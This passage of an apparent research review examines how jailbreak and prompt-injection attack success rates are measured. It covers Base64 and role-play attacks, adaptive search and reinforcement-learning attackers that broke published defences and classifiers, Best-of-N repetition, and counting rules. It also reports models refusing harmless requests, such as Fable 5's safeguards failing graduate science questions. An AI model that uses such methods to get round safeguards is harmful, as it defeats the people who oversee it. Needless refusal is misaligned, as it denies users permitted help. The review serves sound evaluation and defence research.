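Wei and colleagues call the other cause, gaps in what safety training covers, mismatched generalisation. To test it, they encoded requests in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 usually could not understand the encoded requests, and the attack succeeded on 3% of them. GPT-4 could often read them, and a version of the attack succeeded on 34%. The more capable model was more vulnerable because its safety training did not cover everything it could read.

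Training a model to refuse one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, but at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The model also refused a harmless request when it was presented through the role-play attacks, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format without considering what the user wanted.

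By 2026 Anthropic seems to have fixed most of the weaknesses that well-known disguises exploit. The security company 0DIN counts how many of its known jailbreaks work on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are a vendor's own counts, and the Fable 5 figure is a minimum because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access to the model. Even so, the trend is consistent with the low h4rm3l rates.

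Either cause could explain why changes of context still work. A plausible professional reason gives the model more grounds to help, which fits the explanation of competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies research and educational framings this way. But safety training may also have contained too few examples of a harmful request in that setting, which would be mismatched generalisation.

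AI4I's results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because outsiders do not know what Anthropic's safety training contained. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty and called their confirmation indirect. For some requests, the explanation may be simpler. A fraud investigator and a fraudster may ask for the same information, and no amount of training can enable a model to reliably tell them apart from one message.

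The subcategory results offer some support for this last explanation. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation and 31.7% about white-collar crime, both subjects on which legitimate professionals ask similar questions. Some context-based failures can be fixed, however. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity behaviours with Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% with Fable 5. Better training could explain the improvement, as could filters that stop Fable 5 from answering.

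### When refusing to engage looks like robustness

Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of attempts across TAP and PAP, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Written refusals count as non-empty, so the empty replies may come from a filter that stopped the model. Each empty reply lowers the attack success rate because it cannot be harmful.

Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a reply:

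| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under TAP but remains large under PAP, so Fable 5 seems better at resisting persuasion when it replies. Franco warns that a model that refuses more often will score better on such tests "without necessarily being harder to break when it does engage".

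This warning is sound, but the adjusted rates can also mislead. If a is the share of attempts that get a reply and s is the success rate among those attempts, the overall success rate is a × s. For Fable 5 under TAP, that is about 0.52 × 9.74%, or 5.0%. If we treat 9.74% as the model's underlying weakness, we assume that the unanswered attempts would have succeeded equally often. Those attempts might have been the most dangerous ones, in which case removing the block would expose a higher rate, or they might have been blatant requests that the model would have refused anyway.

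The 5.02% figure is better for measuring how often an attacker gets harmful help from the whole system, because a block protects the public however it works. A developer studying the model's own refusals needs the rate among answered attempts. Neither figure measures how much the blocks hinder ordinary users.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent capability tests in which Fable 5's safeguards refused harmless questions. Counting refusals as failures cut its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A robustness test should therefore include harmless requests similar to the forbidden ones, so that a model cannot score well by refusing every request on the subject.

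In other tasks, the safeguards passed Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8. If that also happened during AI4I's tests, some of the replies that Franco attributes to Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8, which makes the comparison between the two models less reliable.

### Fixed templates can still win

Other 2026 studies support testing beyond plain forbidden requests, but they don't all find that adaptive attacks are strongest. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied merged models. Developers make these by adding the weight changes from a specialist model to a general one. A version of Gemma-2-9B merged with a mathematics model complied with 2% of plain forbidden requests. The rate rose to 60% with the best of six public jailbreak templates for each request.

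Those templates are fixed, so the jump shows the value of trying known jailbreaks but doesn't measure the effect of adapting attacks. The original Gemma had already failed on 64% under the same templates, so merging did not cause the weakness. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the problem in both versions.

On merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the templates succeeded on 66% to 76% of behaviours. GCG, the white-box search, reached 28% to 38% with a short run, and PAIR reached 16% with a limited budget. Franco found the opposite order. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had trained its models against familiar templates more thoroughly than the makers of these small open models had. Adaptive attacks have the greatest advantage against models whose developers have already blocked the known jailbreaks.

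A new fixed attack can also beat those defences. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that one such attack averaged 80.7% on three frontier models, well above existing attacks, so an attack's novelty may matter as well as its adaptivity.

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used optimisers, software designed to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. GPT-5.1 scored each reply for danger from 0 to 1, and the optimisers searched for instructions that raised the average score. The best optimiser raised it from 0.09 to 0.79 on Qwen 3 8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

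Many partly harmful replies can produce the same average danger as fewer very harmful ones, so an average of 0.79 does not mean that 79% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also reported the same score that they had set the optimiser to increase, as IHO did with StrongREJECT, and checked only 25 replies by hand. The increase on Qwen is too large to dismiss, but it applies to attackers who can write the system prompt, which consumer chatbot users normally cannot do.

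### The attacker can matter more than the judge

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence on Opus 4.8. CART (Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming) is a Microsoft Research system that revises prompts, as PAIR and TAP do, but also uses earlier failures to decide which kind of risk to test next.

For each risk category r, CART records the number of tests n and failures f. In many of its rounds, it draws a random value for each category from

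θᵣ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and tests the category with the highest value. An untested category has an average draw of 0.5. After ten tests without a failure, the average falls to 1/12, or about 8%, while five failures in ten tests keep it at 0.5. CART therefore returns to weak areas but still samples uncertain ones. This gives it better coverage than a search that pursues only its first success.

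CART runs more tests where it predicts failures, so its failure rates cannot estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues also count errors such as invented facts and needless refusals as failures, so the failure rates are not jailbreak rates. On tests of whether Opus 4.8 followed the right instructions, its average risk score rose from 0.07 with fixed prompts to 1.60 with CART, on a scale up to 5. The two sets of tests differed in content and perhaps in difficulty, so adaptation may not explain the whole rise.

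CART's most useful result for comparing models is that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the attacker. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, Zhang and colleagues tried every pairing of seven attackers and seven judges. The failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for fixed prompts. It averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation between pairings, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Each pairing was run only once, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to attribute to chance.

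Franco used a newer Qwen attacker on Fable 5.1 and did not run it on Fable 5, which weakens AI4I's finding that Fable 5.1 is less robust. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks about equally, whereas PAP's rose far more than TAP's. But the newer attacker could have improved most at persuasion. Until someone runs both attackers on both models, it is unclear how much of the change came from Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released newer Claude models, which need testing with the same attacker on each version.

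## Twelve defences retested with adaptive attacks

The tests described so far applied a few ready-made attacks to whole models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90%. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

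### Defences against two kinds of attack

Two of the 12 defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, address jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, in which the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. The researchers tested eight of those ten on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant handles email, calendars and chat messages. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the outsider's task, for instance by sending an email the user never asked for.

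A model can safely refuse a jailbreak, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an assistant that meets an injection still has to finish the user's work. A defence that stops attacks by abandoning the task therefore doesn't solve the problem, and a fair test must also measure how much ordinary work the assistant completes.

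The 12 defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised safety instruction.
- **Training.** The designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to block suspicious text.
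- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions.

### Four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats a loop much like PAIR's, and the four kinds differ in who or what proposes the next attempt.

The researchers used GCG as the gradient attack and ran it only against RPO because they consider gradient methods unreliable on text. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained an attacker model on its own successes. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case, or at least 160 attempts, and had access to the method section of the paper describing the defence. Against the two jailbreak defences, its score combined a judge's verdict with the probability that the target assigned to a harmful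 reply, so the attack used information beyond the target's text.

The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write eight new versions at a time from a pool of earlier attempts. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, and the program kept strong candidates that differed from one another. The search stopped after 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

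Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the attacker's computing power. This follows the practice in cryptography, where a defence may rely on being hard to break only if breaking it takes more computing power than current technology can supply. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure by that standard.

### Results under fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search had success rates above 95%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench behaviours against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. PIGuard was the most effective filter, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure they were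 not merely exploiting the scoring.

These pairs of figures show the largest contrasts. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Results on two ordinary commercial models are more mixed:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries when the search succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
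|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any of the defences worked. The search succeeded on 75% of the undefended cases.

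Some defences reduced the search's success rate. Spotlighting lowered it by 28 points on GPT-5 Mini, a drop unlikely to be due to chance with about 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences are no more robust than an undefended model, but that fits the Gemini results better than this GPT-5 Mini result. PIGuard lowered the rate by 29 points on Gemini but also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed.

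### What a smaller budget would have shown

Although Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded how much computation their attacks used, their search often needed few queries. It broke undefended Gemini in every case, with a median of 13 queries, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised that median by one. The medians exclude failed searches, as PAIR's "queries per success" did, but at most 5% of searches failed.

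MetaSecAlign shows how a small budget can change the verdict on a defence. It is a version of the open model Llama-3.3 70B, so the two are directly comparable:

| Model | Search success within 800 queries | Median queries when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 37 |

A test that allows few queries may overstate how well a defence works. If an evaluator had stopped at 36 queries, at most half of the successful searches on MetaSecAlign would have finished, so the attack's success rate would have been 48% or less. The rate against the original Llama would have been above 50%, and perhaps far above. The evaluator might have concluded that the training had made the model much safer, when it had mainly made the attack take longer.

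The delay does little to stop an attacker who can rehearse on their own copy of the assistant, because they need only a few more queries. It helps more against an attacker who must plant a new email in a victim's inbox each time, since they may be caught before the thirty-seventh attempt.

Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker made almost no progress at first, so an evaluator who stopped early would have reported that the defence was robust. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly improved on them until it bypassed the defence in every case. But more queries do not always help, because the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200. The researchers think that several independent runs would do better than one long one.

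The results on Circuit Breakers depend just as heavily on the attack. With 512 scored replies per behaviour, Limbach and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0% for GCG and 62% to 72% for IHO, while Nasr and colleagues' attacker reached 100%. Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of budget, because they used different behaviours and judges, and Nasr and colleagues' attacker saw probabilities and a description of the defence. Scoring could explain much of the gap between the two adaptive attacks, since IHO also reached 100% on its training behaviours under a looser threshold. However, that threshold raised GCG's success rate only to 7%.

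In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated testing had defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, with no feedback except whether each query was flagged. The testing took 660,000 and 800,000 queries and triggered many flags, so the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across requests.

### People compared with the search program

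Nasr and colleagues could compare human participants with the search on 29 scenarios, each combining a defence, a model and a task. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the best of them needed as few as 50 queries.

Up to about 500 people attempted each scenario, and the group counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one will succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The automated search had only one run per scenario, and its results varied widely from run to run.

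Individual participants' results were closer to the search's. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The search missed weaknesses that people found, which is a good reason to use both, but the comparison does not show that a typical skilled person beats the search.

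The share of human submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much weaker. The competition paid people to shorten attacks that already worked, so many submissions may have come from participants who had already broken the defence. Differences in skill and persistence could also have affected the rates.

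### Objections to the study

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) agree that weak tests overestimate robustness, but argue that tests should also account for the cost of an attack. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose methods that are worth the cost. Making attacks expensive may therefore help a defender as much as making them fail.

They propose measuring the computation an attack needs to succeed on half the behaviours. Let R(k) be the share of behaviours broken within k steps, and C(k) the average computation used by then. The cost is

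C₅₀ = the smallest C(k) for which R(k) ≥ 0.5

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG used about 400 trillion operations, PAIR used 39 trillion and a set of known templates used 23 trillion. Each attack had at most ten steps, so a limit on steps alone would not have accounted for these differences in computation.

The measure includes the computation used to run the target model, which makes larger models look more resistant. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against a 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model needs about 14 times as much computation to process the same text, so most of the increase comes from its size rather than greater resistance. The limit of ten steps also puts GCG at a disadvantage, because its designers used 500.

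The UK institute measures effort in working time. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that its team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", but it includes the human work that query counts leave out.

Nasr and colleagues answer this objection in the original paper by applying the standard from cryptography, under which a few days of GPU time are not a serious barrier. The objection also has little force against the AgentDojo results, since almost anyone could afford the median of 14 queries. It applies more to the reinforcement-learning attacks, because they required many more attempts and training a model.

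Limbach and colleagues also object that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence by hand and used a closed attacker model, so others cannot easily apply it as a standard test. Nasr and colleagues reply that people in computer security have always had to assume that attackers know a system's design and tailor their methods to it. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend time attacking it by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

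The MELON results give some evidence of how much the tailoring mattered. With no information about the defence, the search succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3 70B. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, but the defence had already failed without that knowledge. The objection about the closed model is harder to answer. He and colleagues could build their own version of the search from open-source software and Nasr and colleagues' settings, but outsiders cannot exactly repeat the 100% result on Circuit Breakers without the same attacker.

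Nasr and colleagues also concede that their success rates are not comparable across all 12 defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the behaviours, tasks and scoring differ. Attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 100% against Circuit Breakers therefore do not show which defence is stronger. Comparisons between defences tested on AgentDojo are more reliable, although the researchers dropped some tasks for Protect AI Detector.

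### Later defences and their adaptive tests

He and colleagues retested seven of the older injection defences on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for part of the increase. Their results support Nasr and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks succeed more often, but the increases are much smaller.

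Their own defence, RETA, trains the assistant to reason at each step about whether its next action serves the user's request. The training attacks come from a simulated attacker that is rewarded for variety as well as success, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one method. Perez and colleagues saw the same loss of variety in 2022.

RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The averages on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, consistent with seven and nine successes in 240 attempts. But with only 40 cases per attack, three successes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 20%.

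For jailbreaks, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested two related defences on five open models that reason before answering. Both use pairs of prompts, a plain forbidden request and a disguised version of it. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal state on the disguised version match the original model's state on the plain one. It minimises

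L = Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is the original model's internal state. The sum runs over every layer and about six tokens at the point where the reply begins. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should then also refuse the disguised one. The other defence, BCT, trains the model to reproduce the original model's written reasoning and answer.

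Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning for each combination of model and defence. In the final test, it had 40 attempts per behaviour:

| Model | Undefended, fixed templates | Undefended, trained attacker | ACT, trained attacker | BCT, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
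| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

GPT-OSS-20B looked by far the safest of the five undefended models under fixed templates, and Gemma the least safe, but GPT-OSS-20B was no safer than Gemma under the trained attacker. Some of the rise from 12.2% to 94% may come from the attacker having 40 attempts, but the fixed test would still have badly misled a developer choosing between the two models.

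Both defences reduced the 94% to 1%. ACT also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 83.1% to 75.2%, and BCT lowered it to 80.7%. ACT's advantage is clearer on the other four models. This may be because ACT affects the decision to refuse before the model starts reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version in which the model decides to comply, models with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with BCT complied.

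The same methods were much weaker against prompt injection. Gemma with ACT failed on 2% of fixed attacks in one benchmark, but on at least 96% of cases under a trained attacker. MetaSecAlign had failed in much the same way. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker succeeded on 37% of cases with ACT and 57% with BCT.

The low jailbreak rates also come from an attacker with a modest budget. It had seven billion parameters and learned from about 1,800 replies by each target, compared with about 92,000 for IHO. It started from examples in the style of PAIR, which was also the source of the disguised requests used to train the defences. Its learning method adds a further limit. For each behaviour, it compares the scores of eight parallel sessions and gives each one a weight

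A = (r − mean of the eight scores) / (their standard deviation)

where r is the session's own score. When every session ends in a refusal, all eight scores are zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. A strong defence produces this result, but so does an attacker too weak to find its first partial success.

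## Microsoft's study of when attack success rates can be compared

MetaSecAlign's apparent safety depended on whether the evaluator stopped after 36 queries or 800. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft asked more generally when a difference between two attack success rates shows that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. They found that well-known jailbreak studies had compared percentages that measured different things, and they reran parts of two of those studies to see how much this mattered.

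### Two conditions and a threat model

An attack success rate estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack will achieve a goal drawn from a certain population of goals. This probability cannot be observed directly. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates: the underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a sound measurement of its own probability (measurement validity).

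They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not show that the new treatment was better. Enrolling more patients would not help, and neither would a confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for a difference in what the researchers measured.

To state the underlying probability, an evaluator specifies a threat model with three parts. The success criterion defines which replies count as undesirable for a given request. The distribution of goals defines which forbidden requests matter and how common each one is. The attack conditions cover the attacker's method, information and resources. The evaluator also needs a counting rule to turn the results of individual attempts into a single rate.

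A test approximates the success criterion with a judge and the distribution of goals with a list of requests. Either approximation can be poor, and the criterion itself can be bad. For example, a team could define an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such replies without error, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Using the same test set and judge does not guarantee either condition, since the attacks may still have different budgets. The judge may also make more mistakes on one target's replies than on another's, which would make the success rates differ even if the targets were equally vulnerable.

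### One reply against the best of 392

The study's main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. This attack leaves the forbidden request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, such as the temperature, that control how the model picks each word. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

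They tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies under each, for 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the judge evaluated that one. For GCG, they ran the usual 500 steps of search and sampled a single reply to the final prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a single-reply rate. PAIR's comparison with GCG and human-written templates had a similar mismatch.

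The extra tries greatly increase the measured success rate. If each reply succeeds with chance p, K independent replies all fail with chance (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is about 0.98, so a request that the model answers only once in a hundred tries will almost certainly count as broken. If every request had the same chance of success, a chance of 0.56% per reply would produce the reported 0.89.

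We can't tell from these two numbers whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a comparable chance by counting a success if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate suffixes works. Limbach and colleagues later did something similar by scoring 512 replies for each attack.

The Microsoft team also tested whether the decoding settings alone affected success rates. They sampled 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

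The one-shot and best-of-49 success rates can move separately because the best-of-49 rate depends on how the chances of success are spread over the requests. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80. Both rates are 20%. Now suppose a higher temperature lowers the chance of an answer to 80% for the first 20 requests and raises it to 5% for the rest. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the expected best-of-49 rate is about 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of change: at higher temperatures, many requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. The gain therefore came from combining random decoding with many tries, not from a setting that made each reply more dangerous.

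Researchers can use the same name for different counting rules, so the name alone doesn't show what they did. In some papers, "Top-1" means that at least one of several attempts at a request worked. In the paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates known jailbreaks, it means the success rate of the single best prompt across all requests.

| Counting rule | What the rate means |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of requests on which one reply succeeds |
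| Best of K | Share of requests on which at least one of K attempts succeeds |
| Best single prompt | Share of requests on which the most successful fixed prompt works |

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar gap between the success rate of the best single version of an attack and the combined rate of all its tested versions. Across two families of attack and three targets, the combined rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher. A developer who saw only the best version's rate would miss the requests on which only other versions succeeded.

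### Asking the same question 50 times

If repeated tries raise the success rate so much, a complicated attack should have to beat simple repetition. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did not test this in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, the second study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. They compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 questions. They allowed up to 50 modifications of the prompt per question, but their baseline was the plain question asked once.

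On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 0.31. The best method, LAA, which combines a hand-written template with random search, reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 questions to the model 50 times, unchanged, and counted a success if any reply passed. At a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. Apart from LAA and Generation Exploitation, which also relies on repeated sampling, none of Chu and colleagues' methods had exceeded 0.58 on this model.

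The two results are not directly comparable, because Chu and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, while Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft used the classifier from Huang and colleagues' paper. The Microsoft team expects the two judges to agree on most replies but did not test this. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. For the repeated requests that Nguyen and colleagues sent to Llama 2, using a simple check for refusal phrases raised the measured success rate from 50% to 100%. A temperature of 2.0 also makes a model's text erratic, and a judge may misclassify some of the resulting nonsense as harmful help.

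The 0.83 figure is good evidence that a baseline of one try was far too weak, but weaker evidence that repetition works as well as the best jailbreak. Even so, anyone who presents a new attack with a best-of-50 rate should also report the success rate of 50 plain repetitions on the same requests, with the same judge.

### Forbidden requests that break no rule

A baseline of 0.31 is suspiciously high for Llama 2, one of the safest models in the study. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many were not harmful, so the baseline does not show that Llama 2 gave harmful help almost a third of the time when simply asked.

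Chu and colleagues wrote ten questions for each of 16 categories of misuse, based on five companies' usage policies. In the "Adult Content" category, one question asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these questions would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

The Microsoft team checked the "Political Activities" category question by question against OpenAI's policy at the time. They judged that answering one of the ten questions would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the questions asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, but didn't name a candidate or an audience. A model that answers "yes, tell me more" has not produced anything forbidden. In the sample replies Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused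 the one question judged a clear violation to answer.

Chu and colleagues had reported that this category had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, above 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. In the Microsoft team's view, that rate mostly measures how readily the models answer permitted questions. This is one team's interpretation of a vaguely worded policy, but the dating-app question does not depend on a close reading of its wording.

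Chu and colleagues' results show how far such questions can distort an average. In six of the 16 categories, the eight models answered at least 78% of the plain questions on average. Those six categories account for more than three-quarters of all the plain questions answered. In several of them, the jailbreaks did worse than the plain questions. For "AI Usage Disclosure", the average success rate fell from 94% to 64%. For hateful content, where the requests were more clearly forbidden, it rose from 6% to 38%. Averaging the two kinds of category together makes the models look less safe and the attacks less effective than they are. On Llama 2, seven of the 17 methods scored lower than the plain questions.

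Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has matched the difficulty of their questions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets of questions reflected what real users ask, a higher attack success rate for political questions than for hate speech would mean more, because it would show which kind of failure is more common in use.

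### Best-of-N as a stronger baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend a tougher version of the repetition test. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sent a newly altered copy on each try until one worked or they reached N tries. The attack uses the target's replies only to decide when to stop, which requires a judge, and not to choose the next changes.

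The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and reviewed every apparent success by hand. With up to 10,000 tries, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 tries, it reached 41% on Claude, which complied with only 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged.

After 500 tries, Best-of-N's random changes had raised the success rate on three commercial models to between 24% and 68%, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for repeating the plain request. Plain repetition therefore stayed below 20% on all three, whereas the Microsoft team reached 83% with it on Llama 2 in 50 tries, although they used a higher temperature, easier questions and an automated judge. Because the strength of plain repetition as a baseline can vary between models, researchers should also compare new attacks with Best-of-N.

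Some query-efficient attacks appear to pass this test comfortably. TriageFuzz's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 25 queries was about twice Best-of-N's with 100. The requests and judges differed, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Best-of-N prompts often succeed by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the same temperature, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. The attack works by varying the inputs, and the researchers found no pattern in which changes succeeded.

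### Does success follow a power law?

Running 10,000 tries on every request is expensive, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from a shorter run. They found that the success rate roughly followed

−log ASR(N) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each target. This is a power law, in which multiplying N by ten always divides the left side by the same amount. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. The law would then predict about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. When the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 tries on text, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

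The power law is odd because the chance that N tries at a single request all fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one try succeeds, and this falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the mix of requests. Easy requests succeed early, leaving harder and harder ones, some with tiny chances of success, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. A power law appears if the number of these very hard requests follows a particular pattern near p = 0. Llama 3 8B did not fit the law in Hughes and colleagues' data, and Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the budget of tries.

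Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then about c × N^(−α), where the fitted curve determines c and α. If a tester has measured the rate at n tries, the forecast for N tries is

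ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points. The obvious alternative, estimating p separately for each request and applying 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an error of 12 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as one that can never succeed.

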